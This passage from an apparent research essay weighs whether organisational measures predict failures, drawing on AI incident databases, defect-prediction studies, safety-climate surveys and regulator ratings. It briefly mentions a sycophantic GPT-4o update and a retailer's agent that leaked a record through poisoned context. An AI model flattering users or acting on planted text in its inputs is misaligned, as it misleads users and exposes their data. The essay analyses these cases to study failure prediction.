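| Pittaras and McGregor | Technical weakness against hostile input | None yet |
| Ezell and colleagues | Missing check, planted text, excessive access, misunderstood input | No category of its own |
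| Mumtaz and colleagues | No monitoring or response plan, unless a report mentions them (or left out as malicious misuse) | None |
| Paul and Nandy | Poisoned context, a kind of retrieval failure | Out of scope |

Counting such labels cannot show whether proximate or systemic causes are more common, because the result depends largely on the labeling scheme. Even the governance study would miss the retailer's rushed launch, because none of its provisions covers how long a company spends on testing.

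### Press reports as evidence

News stories can also affect which cause a researcher records. Two weeks before the NTSB ruled on the Tempe crash, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. After the ruling, METRO Magazine emphasised Uber's inadequate safety culture. Bus and Motorcoach News listed the pedestrian, the car's owner, its operator and the regulators as "probable causes", although the NTSB had named only the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A researcher who coded the crash from just one of these articles could attribute it to the software, the company or all four of the listed parties, depending on the article.

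Large studies often have only one article per incident to go on. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 9,705 entries from three public collections of incidents, with one media article for each entry. They had a language model extract what companies, courts and others reportedly did after each incident, and could classify 6,893 of the entries. They note that they did not check whether these responses took place. A study that coded causes from the same articles would need a similar warning.

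The choice of incidents is another problem, because journalists seldom hear about failures that companies notice and fix quietly. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the finding that outsiders discovered 95% of incidents is partly a result of how the database collects cases.

### The missing comparison group

Suppose that none of these problems existed and that exactly 93% of failed deployments had lacked basic governance. That figure would be the recall of missing governance as a warning sign. Its precision, the risk for a deployment that lacks governance, is:

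risk = base rate × (share of failures that lacked governance / share of all deployments that lack it)

The studies of incidents supply only the first share, because they leave out deployments that did not fail. Imagine 5,000 deployments, of which 100 fail, and 93 of those 100 lacked governance. The result depends on how common missing governance is among all 5,000:

| Share of all deployments without governance | Failures among those without it | Failures among those with it |
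|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 of 2,500 (3.7%) | 7 of 2,500 (0.3%) |
| 93% | 93 of 4,650 (2%) | 7 of 350 (2%) |
| 97% | 93 of 4,850 (1.9%) | 7 of 150 (4.7%) |

In the first row, a deployment without governance is about 13 times as likely to fail as one with it. In the second, both groups fail at the base rate of 2%, so knowing about governance does not help predict failure. In the third, deployments with governance fail more often, perhaps because companies take more care over dangerous systems. A study of only the 100 failures would report the same 93% in all three cases.

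Counts of component failures also leave out how often each component is used. If a quarter of failures begin in retrieval, this may only mean that most systems of this kind use retrieval.

The Tempe investigation allows a rough comparison between Uber and other developers on one organisational condition, whether they had submitted a safety report. The federal road safety regulator had invited developers of automated cars to report on their own safety practices, and Uber did so only after the crash. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted reports, while 62 had permission to test in California alone. At least 46 of those 62, about three-quarters, had not submitted one. Checking for missing reports would have flagged Uber before the crash, but also most of its competitors.

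### Hindsight and outcome bias

Investigators also know the outcome, which affects how they interpret the evidence. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, along with four possible outcomes, and told some of them which outcome had supposedly happened. Those people judged that outcome to have been more likely from the start than people who weren't told. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still could not ignore it.

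In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that outcomes also influence how people judge a decision, an effect called outcome bias. In one of their cases, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. All participants learned the same odds of success, but some read that the man had survived and others that he had died. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Those who were asked whether the outcome should matter said it should not.

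Hindsight makes it easy to overrate a warning sign. After the Tempe crash, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He may well be right that an informed person could have expected such a crash eventually, but Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. From a prediction without a time or a rate, Uber could not have estimated how dangerous the next 1,000 runs were, and a regulator could not have judged whether Uber was more dangerous than its competitors.

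Outcome bias can affect which decisions get labelled as causes. Uber removed the second operator after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record the car's mistakes, which had been that operator's main task. After a death, this looks like the removal of a safeguard, but a reviewer might have called it sensible streamlining if no crash had followed. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to trust its A/B test over a few uneasy testers would probably have seemed reasonable if users had continued to like the update.

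### Disagreement and where to stop

Two people can read the same file and choose different causes. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the two coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84. If this refers to their five categories, chance agreement would be about 20%, so the coders agreed on roughly 87% of the incidents. That is a good result, but the coders had already gone through two rounds of reconciling their differences, and Paul and Nandy do not report kappa before those rounds. Mumtaz and colleagues leave comparing their automated coding with expert judgement to future research.

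High agreement between coders also shows only that they apply a scheme in the same way. If two coders both ignore management, they will agree that it was not a cause even when it was.

Unlike NASA's investigators, people who study AI failures have no shared rule for how far back to trace causes. In the Tempe case, the NTSB looked beyond Uber to the state of Arizona and the federal regulator's voluntary guidance. OpenAI stopped at its own launch process, and its account does not discuss who made the decision or whether a deadline or a competitor influenced it. In the case of the mismatched search index, the coding stopped at the boundary between two components. A researcher who combined the three cases would find organisational causes reaching up to the government in the first, a flawed launch process in the second and no organisational causes in the third. These differences could reflect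 how the organisations worked, or only how far each investigation went.

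## Organisational measures as predictors of software defects

Software companies hold records that studies of AI incidents lack. For every part of a large program, including the parts that never failed, a company can look up who edited the code, how thoroughly testers checked it and what went wrong after release. Researchers have used these records to predict which parts will fail, and a few have compared organisational measures with measures of the code as predictors.

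### The Windows Vista study

In a widely cited comparison, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied 3,404 binaries from Microsoft's Windows Vista, with more than 50 million lines of code between them. A binary is a compiled file, such as a program or a library that several programs share. Microsoft's version control system logged every edit, and its personnel records showed who reported to whom. From these, Nagappan and colleagues calculated eight measures for each binary. They illustrate them with an invented company whose engineers edited one binary 250 times:

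| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | Current employees who edited the binary | 32 |
| Number of ex-engineers | People who edited it and have left the company | 0 |
| Edit frequency | Edits to its source code | 250 |
| Depth of master ownership | How far down the hierarchy the "owner" is, meaning the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | Level 2 |
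| Percentage of organisation contributing | The owner's staff as a share of the division | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Organisational code ownership | Share of edits from the owner's division | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Overall organisation ownership | Share of the editing engineers who work for the owner | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Organisation intersection factor | Divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

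The measures reflect the old software engineering idea that quality suffers when many people have to coordinate. Thirty-two engineers form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and misunderstandings can arise in any of them. Nagappan and colleagues therefore expected more failures in binaries that many people from distant parts of the company had edited, and fewer where one manager close to the work was responsible.

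They combined the measures by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a₁x₁ + … + a₈x₈))

Here x₁ to x₈ are the eight measures, and the computer chooses c and the weights a₁ to a₈ to fit cases with known outcomes. The outcome was whether a binary was failure-prone, meaning that it had more than a certain number of failures in the first six months after release. Nagappan and colleagues fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to classify the remaining 1,136, flagging those with p above 0.5. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

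They also built five rival models from other information. Four used, respectively, churn (how much and how often the code changed), complexity (properties such as the code's length and the number of paths through it), dependencies (the code's links to other binaries) and coverage (the share of the code that tests had run). The fifth used only the number of bugs found before release, so it comes closest of the five to a test of the finished component.

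| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Pre-release bugs | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model had the highest precision and recall. For every 100 failure-prone binaries, it flagged about 97 binaries, of which about 84 were failure-prone. The churn model flagged about 102, of which about 80 were failure-prone. The coverage model was nearly as precise as the organisational model, but it missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries.

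This is good evidence that organisational measures can predict failures better than a bug count. The predictions' absolute quality is harder to judge because Nagappan and colleagues do not report what share of all binaries was failure-prone. If half were, a precision of 86% is impressive, but if three-quarters were, flagging binaries at random would have come fairly close. They also tested each kind of information separately, so their results do not show how much organisational measures would add to all the others combined.

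### A replication with a different winner

Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015) repeated the study in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, using 1.5 million lines of code from a large commercial database product. They made predictions for 4,855 functions, the small named blocks that make up a program. The company had not stored data on coverage or dependencies, and no developer had left during the period, so seven organisational measures remained.

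| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Code churn | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Code complexity | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Pre-release bugs | 70.8% | 99.0% |

Organisational measures again predicted defects better than code churn, but the bug count, which had predicted them poorly on Vista, now did better than all the other measures. The model based on it missed only 1 in 100 defective functions (the paper's text swaps the two figures for this model).

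Caglayan and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they predicted defects in functions instead of binaries. A typical file in the product contained more than 500 functions, and nearly every file had at least one defect, so a forecast for whole files would have flagged almost all of them. A bug that testers have traced to one function gives precise information about it. Functions in the same file presumably often share a few engineers and managers, which would make it hard to tell them apart using organisational measures. This fits the theory of screening off, under which a proximate measurement predicts better once it is accurate enough.

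The two studies differed in other ways too. Caglayan and colleagues had to reconstruct the company's hierarchy from records of who had handled which issue, and their product was much smaller than Vista. Their final model kept only four of their seven measures, whereas all eight had helped in the Vista model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the new ranking.

### Edit counts under another name

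Edit frequency is a strange measure to call organisational, since Nagappan and colleagues also used it as one of the three measures in their churn model. Caglayan and colleagues add that the number of engineers might belong with churn too, because its correlation with the number of edits was 0.84 in their data.

Both models contained the edit count, so this overlap does not explain the organisational model's lead in the Vista result. That lead must have come from the model's other seven measures, but the published figures do not show how much of it came from the reporting hierarchy and how much from headcount.

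A more serious problem is that causation may run the other way. When a binary has many bugs before release, managers assign more engineers to fix it, and every fix is an edit. The numbers of engineers and edits would then be high because the binary was already buggy, and the organisational model would predict failures well partly because it indirectly measured those bugs. A manager deciding what to test next could still use the predictions, but they would be weaker evidence that the organisation was the underlying cause.

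### The dispute over code ownership

Later researchers focused on one organisational condition, whether anyone is clearly responsible for a piece of code. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. They defined a minor contributor to a binary as an engineer who had made less than 5% of the changes to it. They expected minor contributors to know the code less well and to break it more often.

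A review by Wilson (2011), also titled *Don't Touch My Code!*, gives the results as rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the binaries in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In Vista, the number of minor contributors had a correlation of 0.86 with failures found before release, compared with 0.75 for the size of the binary. For failures after release, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69. In Windows 7, minor contributors had a correlation of 0.93 with failures before release but only 0.25 with failures after it, compared with 0.37 for complexity. Many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet when Bird and colleagues did the analysis, which lowered all the correlations with failures after release. Even so, ownership's clear advantage in predicting the failures testers would find largely disappeared for those users would experience. Bird and colleagues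 still found that binaries with more minor contributors had more failures after they allowed for size and other known factors.

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), looked for the same pattern in seven open-source Java systems. They tried four set-ups, combining large or small units of code with long or short histories. Fewer than half of the systems had a correlation they considered significant in the best set-up, and none did in the worst. The size of the code mattered more than its ownership. In one system, Eclipse's Java tools, the correlation between minor contributors and faults was 0.77, but it fell to 0.47 once they controlled for package size.

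The bug data in that study came from public collections that miss many bugs and mislabel others. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, therefore picked out the bug fixes in seven other projects by hand. This time they found the link with ownership, but it added little. The number of minor contributors correlated with the total number of developers at between 0.90 and 1.00. In every project, the most informative measure was the number of developers, edits or lines.

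Part of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between kinds of project. Most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one binary, while between 50% and 79% of the developers in these open-source projects were only ever minor contributors, so counting minor contributors there amounts to counting people. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had already compared Vista with the open-source projects Eclipse and Firefox and found that the strength of the effect depended on how a project was run.

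However, open-source developers have long held that more people looking at code find its bugs sooner. Foucault and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rahman and Devanbu, who examined individual lines of code and found that faulty code was strongly associated with a single developer's work.

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), confirmed an earlier finding at Microsoft that code ownership is linked to defects, using data from Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Their ownership model identified buggy files with a median precision of 74% and recall of 38%, and buggy directories with 76% and 60%. They excluded bug-fixing edits from their ownership measures, but including them made little difference. This counts against the worry that ownership measures only reflect how much repair a file has needed.

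They report that a model based only on edit counts did far worse, but they give its precision as exactly 19% for every product, for both files and directories. The products had different numbers of bugs, so identical figures are very unlikely, and the size of the gap is hard to trust.

Greiler and colleagues' most interesting result for comparing distant and near causes is that, for directories, their most purely organisational measures were among the weakest predictors of defects. These measures counted how many different managers, at three levels of the company, had staff working on the same code. The best predictor was the share of edits made by the person who had contributed least to the directory.

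Interviews with engineers suggest why weak ownership of a file is an ambiguous sign. The Office team discouraged strong personal ownership so that people could move around, but had an expert approve each change. Engineers worried about files that had ended up with many editors unplanned, but not about files the team shared on purpose, and an edit log looks much the same in both cases.

### Process measures and product measures

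Process measures, such as edit counts, churn and ownership, describe how people changed the code. Product measures, such as length and complexity, describe the code as it stands. *Re-evaluating Method-Level Bug Prediction* (Pascarella, Palomba and Bacchelli, 2018) summarises earlier comparisons. Graves and colleagues found that product measures predicted defects poorly, and Moser and colleagues found in two studies that process measures were better predictors. D'Ambros and colleagues compared many approaches and found that none worked best everywhere.

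Most process measures describe the history of one component, so their success at predicting defects doesn't show that systemic causes are better predictors. A file that engineers have rewritten ten times in a month is suspicious whoever manages them. The Vista study is more relevant here than most because it included the reporting hierarchy, and the ownership studies are relevant because they deal with responsibility.

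### Why random splits flatter a model

Nagappan and colleagues took all their measures of Vista's organisation before the failures occurred. But they fitted their formula to Vista's own failures, so nobody could have used it on the day of release, when Microsoft had failure records only for earlier versions of Windows.

A random split hides this difficulty. Suppose that in one release a newly formed networking team struggles, and its binaries happen to have many contributors. A random split puts about two-thirds of those binaries in the training set and the rest in the test set. The model learns to associate many contributors with defects, and its predictions hold up on the test set because the same team's binaries are in both sets. By the next release, the networking team may have improved and a small graphics team may be struggling instead. The model would then flag the wrong binaries.

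Pascarella and colleagues measured how much this can matter by predicting bugs in individual methods, the Java equivalent of functions, in 13 open-source Java projects. They first followed the procedure of an earlier study by Giger and colleagues. They divided the methods at random into ten groups, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. Then they trained models on one release and predicted bugs in the next. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

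| Measures used | Random groups | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Process | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.53 |

In the realistic test, the models were barely better than guessing, and process measures lost their advantage. Median precision was still 71%, which shows that precision alone can make a poor model look good.

The older procedure had another flaw besides random grouping. Researchers counted edits and bugs over the same period and labelled a method buggy if anyone had fixed a bug in it. Every fix is an edit, so the edit count included the fixes used to label methods as buggy. This probably explains why process measures lost more than product measures did. The Vista study avoided this flaw by counting only edits made before release and failures that came after it, so its results would presumably have held up better.

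An earlier replication comes closer to isolating the effect of how the data are split. In *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects* (2011), Premraj and Herzig compared code measures with network measures, which describe how each file depends on others and so give some information about the system as a whole. In three open-source projects, network measures predicted defects clearly better across 300 random splits. When they used one release to predict the next, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of measure. Both tests used the same measures and bug records and differed only in the choice of training and test data.

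Time-ordered forecasts can succeed. In *Putting it All Together* (2009), Bird and several of the same colleagues combined a network of dependencies with a network of who had worked on what. They predicted failure-prone components in the next release with precision and recall as high as 85%. However, they worked with larger units. Premraj and Herzig point out that for Eclipse these were plug-ins, which can each contain several hundred files. Forecasts for such large units are easier to get right but less useful to a tester deciding where to look.

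The Vista measures could have been tested in the same way, by fitting a formula to Vista and using it to forecast failures in Windows 7. Without such a test, the 2008 result shows that the organisational measures and failures were correlated within one release, but only suggests that a manager could have used the measures to forecast failures.

### What carries over to AI systems

Much of an AI system is ordinary software. The furniture retailer's agent depends on a page loader, a customer database and an email program, and there is no obvious reason for ownership to matter less for these than for parts of Windows. If five teams had edited the page loader and none was responsible for it, that would be a reason to test it more thoroughly.

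The studies also suggest that organisational measures do better on larger units. They predicted defects better than other measures did for Vista's binaries but worse for the database product's functions, and Greiler and colleagues identified a larger share of the buggy directories than of the buggy files. A deployment decision concerns a whole system, which is larger still, so organisational measures may work well there too. This is an extrapolation, though, because the units in each study all came from one product or a handful of products.

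The Vista study compared binaries that shared one company, one chief executive and roughly one deadline. If the deadline made all of them worse, comparing them would not reveal it. The study shows that scattered responsibility can help identify defect-prone components within a company, but it does not test whether hurrying or ignoring warnings, two conditions that worry safety engineers, makes some companies have more failures than others.

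This method is harder to apply to the model at the centre of an AI system. Engineers do not edit the model line by line, and a training run can change all of its behaviour at once, so it does not have thousands of separately owned parts to compare. Researchers could instead count how many teams had changed the training data or the reward signals before each release. That count might have been informative about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined several changes. But OpenAI had made only five such updates in about a year, while Nagappan and colleagues had 3,404 binaries. A useful study would have to pool releases from many companies, and those companies would need to record the same information.

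AI agents that write code also complicate measures of ownership, because the studies of ownership counted edits by people. If one agent makes most of the edits to every file, it will appear as the strong owner of them all, and ownership will no longer distinguish between files. If the log instead records the engineer who ran the agent as the author, she will appear to own code she may never have read. Attribution was already unsettled before agents wrote code. *Code Ownership* (2024) compared ways of calculating ownership across 25 releases of seven systems, and warns that the choice of method can lead researchers to identify the wrong person as the owner.

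Ownership was supposed to indicate that somebody understood the code and would look after it. For code written by agents, a closer measure of this might be how many current employees have reviewed a file and can explain what it does. Companies could record this now and check one release later whether the files nobody could explain were the ones that failed.

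## Safety surveys and company ratings tested against later accidents

The software studies compared parts of a few products, most of them made by a single company. Psychologists who study workplace accidents have compared whole work groups, sites and companies, and some have surveyed employees first and then recorded who got hurt. Regulators have done something similar with the firms they oversee. Most of the accidents were falls, cuts and crashes, which differ from AI failures such as a chatbot leaking a record, but these studies do test whether the state of an organisation predicts later harm.

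### From a questionnaire to a group score

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it by asking employees how much they agree with a list of statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) gives examples of both general and industry-specific statements. "Safety is given a high priority by management" would suit any workplace. A questionnaire for the trucking industry includes "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety", and agreeing with that statement counts against the company.

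A group's score is the average of its members' answers, provided that they more or less agree. A common check compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Suppose five security engineers at the furniture retailer respond to the statement that safety problems are promptly corrected with 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. Their average is 2 and their variance is 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. *Workplace Safety*, a review of 90 studies by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), gives 0.70 as an example of acceptable agreement, so the average of 2 would count as the team's safety climate. If the engineers had answered 1, 5, 1, 5 and 3, the average would be 3, but it would not represent a shared view.

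A climate score measures an organisation, but it depends on what its employees have noticed. They may know about skipped tests that no outsider would hear of. They also know about recent accidents, so the timing of the survey matters.

### Surveys before and after injuries

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which averages correlations from many studies and gives larger studies more weight. It separates studies that surveyed people before the injuries from studies that surveyed them afterwards. A negative correlation means that groups with a better safety climate had fewer injuries.

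| | Survey first, then injuries | Injuries first, then survey |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 11 | 10 |
| Groups or organisations | 448 | 251 |
| Average correlation | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| 95% credibility interval | −0.65 to 0.18 | −0.66 to 0.08 |

Only the first column is about prediction. Someone who has just seen a colleague break an arm may well think less of the company's safety rules than they did the week before. Many researchers had used surveys taken after injuries as evidence that a poor safety climate leads to injuries, but Beus and colleagues argue that these studies measure how injuries affect climate. If a regulator surveyed the retailer's staff a week after the leak, bad scores would not show that a survey before the launch would have given warning.

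The two averages are too close, and the studies too few, to show that one effect is larger than the other. The later surveys also had more questions about things other than climate (an average of 28% of questions, compared with 4%), many of them about how dangerous the job was. A roofer's job is dangerous even at a well-run firm, so these questions measure the hazards of the work and can make climate look more closely tied to injuries than it is.

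The correlation of −0.24 slightly overstates how well a forecaster could predict injuries from safety climate. Beus and colleagues corrected it for measurement error in the questionnaires, to estimate how closely injuries would follow climate if climate could be measured perfectly. A regulator has only the uncorrected questionnaire scores, for which the average correlation was −0.22. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in injuries between groups.

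Suppose a regulator surveyed 1,000 sites and flagged the 100 with the worst safety climate. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 18 of those 100 would later be among the 100 sites with the most injuries, compared with 10 if the regulator had picked at random. Precision and recall would both be 18%. The survey could help the regulator decide which sites to inspect first, but it would be a poor reason to close a site.

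The correlation also varies widely between settings. A credibility interval estimates how much the true correlation varies, after allowing for chance differences between samples. Here the interval runs from −0.65, which would make climate a very good predictor, to 0.18, which would mean slightly more injuries where the climate was better. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in eight would have a correlation above zero. Someone using a climate survey in a new industry, such as AI development, could not assume that it would perform as it does on average.

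Climate scores also seem to go out of date. The studies counted injuries for about nine months on average, and those that counted for longer found weaker correlations. The length of the period accounted for 39% of the differences between studies, though with only 11 results, one or two unusual studies could have produced much of this pattern. Beus and colleagues suggest that over a longer period a merger, new equipment or the injuries themselves may change the climate. Johnson (2007), in *The predictive validity of safety climate*, gave 292 employees a 16-question survey and found that it predicted accidents over the next five months.

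Questions about management's commitment to safety best predicted later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. This was the only topic whose credibility interval (−0.41 to −0.18) excluded zero. Questions about whether people report safety problems did equally well, but in only three studies. Groups that gave better ratings to their safety procedures or communication had more injuries later (a correlation of 0.19 for each), although these figures came from four studies and could easily be due to chance. If the pattern held at AI companies, asking engineers whether managers take safety seriously would be more informative than asking about the quality of the written procedures.

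The evidence is weakest for serious harm, which a company deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system would care about most. The correlation was −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries needing more than first aid, compared with −0.26 in studies that also counted minor ones. The −0.08 comes from just two studies covering 50 groups, so the difference could be due to chance.

Underreporting of injuries probably makes safety surveys look like worse predictors than they are. A 2009 US government audit suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment. If that fear is most common where the safety climate is poor, the records will miss the most injuries at the sites that a survey would flag.

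### The worker or the workplace

A 2006 meta-analysis by the British psychologist Sharon Clarke, which Beus and colleagues discuss, had found the opposite about timing. The correlation was −0.33 when the survey came before the injuries and −0.22 when it came after. But Clarke combined studies of individuals with studies of groups, and one person's opinion of the climate is more weakly linked to injuries than a group's shared opinion. If most of her studies that surveyed people after injuries were about individuals, as in Beus and colleagues' later collection, that could have lowered the second figure.

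The difference between individuals and groups also matters when comparing distant causes with near ones. Christian and colleagues compared personal factors with conditions at work. In their model, personality and climate affect workers' safety knowledge and motivation. These affect how safely workers behave, and their behaviour affects accidents. The researchers expected the nearer causes to have stronger correlations.

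| Measure | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| A worker's conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| A worker's own view of the climate | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| The group's shared view of the climate | 0.51 | −0.39 |

Knowledge was the best predictor of safe behaviour, as expected, but its correlation with accidents was not statistically significant. Of these four measures, group climate correlated most strongly with accidents. Its correlation was also stronger than that of safe behaviour (−0.31), the cause closest to the accident in the model.

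The comparison is uneven, so this result is weaker evidence for the distant cause than it appears. Whether one careless worker has an accident this year is largely luck, and much of that luck averages out in a group of 30. Any group measure therefore has an advantage over an individual one. When both measures concern individuals, conscientiousness (−0.26) predicts accidents better than climate (−0.14). A fair comparison would set a group's climate against its members' average conscientiousness, for which Christian and colleagues give no figure.

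The −0.39 is also a poor guide to forecasting because only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time. Most of the others measured climate and accidents at the same time, so their results may partly reflect how accidents changed people's opinions. The −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found using surveys taken before injuries is a better estimate.

A personality test is a component test. Clarke and Ivan Robertson found correlations with accidents of 0.27 for low conscientiousness and 0.26 for low agreeableness, though they included accidents outside work, such as car crashes. *Contrasting perceptual, attitudinal and dispositional approaches to accident involvement*, another of Clarke's meta-analyses, compared three kinds of measure directly. Agreeableness predicted accidents best, followed by workers' perceptions of safety and then their attitudes to safety, but none of the three was strongly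 related to accidents. For individual workers, then, the component test predicts accidents at least as well as the organisational measure.

Many later studies have not settled which kind of measure predicts better. Jiang and colleagues combined 120 samples with 81,213 people to test whether questionnaires written for one industry work better than general ones. The specialised questionnaires were better at predicting how safely people behaved. They were no better at predicting accidents and injuries, and the general ones were better at predicting other adverse events. A survey written for AI developers might therefore describe their habits well without predicting incidents any better than a general survey.

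Recent studies also often measure safety climate and injuries at the same time, presumably because following workers over time is expensive. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Korean workers, and *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) did it at four sites in Tanzania. Such studies can show that climate and injuries are correlated, but not which came first.

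### Fires and chemical releases

A low injury rate does not mean that a plant is safe from explosions, because precautions that prevent many injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding handrails, do not stop a tower from overflowing with fuel. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reviewed BP's American refineries and concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its processes were under control.

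*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied accidents of this second kind, which are closer to the failures of a complex AI system than slips and falls are. The researchers surveyed employees of a large manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals, using 12 statements, some taken from the survey of BP's refineries. They matched the answers of 7,728 people at 62 sites with each site's fires, releases and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after it.

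They concluded that safety climate is related about equally strongly to incidents before and after the survey, but the evidence for the following year is weak. Comparing 12 statements with 12 categories of incident gave 144 correlations for that year. Five were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. All five involved only two statements, that the site was kept tidy and that health and safety problems were promptly corrected. For the year before the survey, ten correlations were significant.

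The strongest result, which is less likely to be chance, is that sites employees rated as tidier had fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44). But tidiness had almost the same correlation (−0.40) with small fires in the previous year. Some sites may simply have more fires every year, so the previous year's count might have predicted fires as well as the survey did. Payne and colleagues did not test whether the survey added anything to a site's own record. They also do not mention adjusting for size, and a large site may be both harder to keep tidy and more likely to have a fire.

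The survey statements that sound most like accident theorists' concerns predicted almost nothing. They covered topics such as whether operators could shut down a process when a safety device failed, and whether managers paid attention to process safety in audits. One reason may be that the company was generally well run and its sites gave similar answers. As with Rose's shared causes of disease, a condition that hardly varies between sites cannot help predict which one will have the next fire. The most serious incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 in damage, were too rare to analyse.

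### Scoring trucking companies

A regulator that oversees many companies and has records of many accidents can test its ratings more thoroughly. In December 2010, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration introduced its Safety Measurement System, which scores trucking and bus companies on two years of roadside inspections and crashes. Inspectors note violations such as worn brakes or a driver who has worked too many hours. The system sorts these into categories, gives more weight to recent and dangerous violations, and ranks each company against others with a similar amount of data. If a company is above a threshold, the agency may send it a warning letter or investigate it.

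The agency tested the system by calculating scores from old records and counting crashes over the following 18 months. In results published in 2014, companies that the system would have flagged had about 4.8 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% more than the roughly 2.7 for the rest. Unlike most safety-climate studies, this test covered a whole industry and used data recorded before the crashes it was meant to predict. The flagged group was clearly riskier, although most of its vehicles did not crash.

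The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system in February 2014. It found that for each of 593 of the roughly 750 regulations it examined, fewer than 1% of companies had a violation, which made it hard to link most individual violations to crashes. Its main objection was that most companies are small and have too few inspections for a reliable score.

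The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose every company is equally careful and inspectors find a violation in 20% of inspections. Among companies with five inspections, about a third would have no violations, while about a quarter would have a violation rate of 40% or more. A company with 500 inspections would almost always score between 16% and 24%. Small companies would therefore fill both the top and the bottom of a simple ranking by chance. Ratings of AI companies, which have far fewer comparable records, would be open to the same error.

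The GAO also pointed out that many companies flagged as high-risk did not crash afterwards, but this criticism is weaker than it sounds. At 4.8 crashes per 100 vehicles, a company with two trucks would expect only about 0.1 crashes in 18 months, so nearly all such companies would have no crash even if the system had correctly identified them as dangerous. Requiring more inspections before scoring a company would make the scores more reliable, but it would leave many small companies without a score.

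Congress ordered a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which reported in 2017. The reviewers judged the basic approach sound but thought many of its details, such as the weights given to violations, needed a better statistical basis. They recommended developing a model like those used to score exams, which would treat each violation as evidence about a company's underlying level of safety. The agency tested such a model and announced in 2023 that it would keep and revise its own system.

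The trucking scores are only partly organisational, because they rate a company by checks on its components (trucks and drivers) and by its past crashes. Worn brakes may well result from a tight maintenance budget, but the scores do not measure the budget. The National Academies also recommended collecting information on how companies pay their drivers and how many leave. Adding this information to the existing scores would directly test whether organisational measures improve a forecast based on component checks.

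### Cross-cutting issues at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to draw such organisational conclusions from what its inspectors find. Since April 2000, it has graded findings by their importance for safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. It also looks for weaknesses that affect many parts of a plant, such as poor decisions or a failure to fix known problems.

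In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The NRC had been rating the plant's performance as good. Investigators later blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety. But, as with the retailer's ticket, people had also failed to act on evidence about a component, including rust and boric acid that kept clogging air filters.

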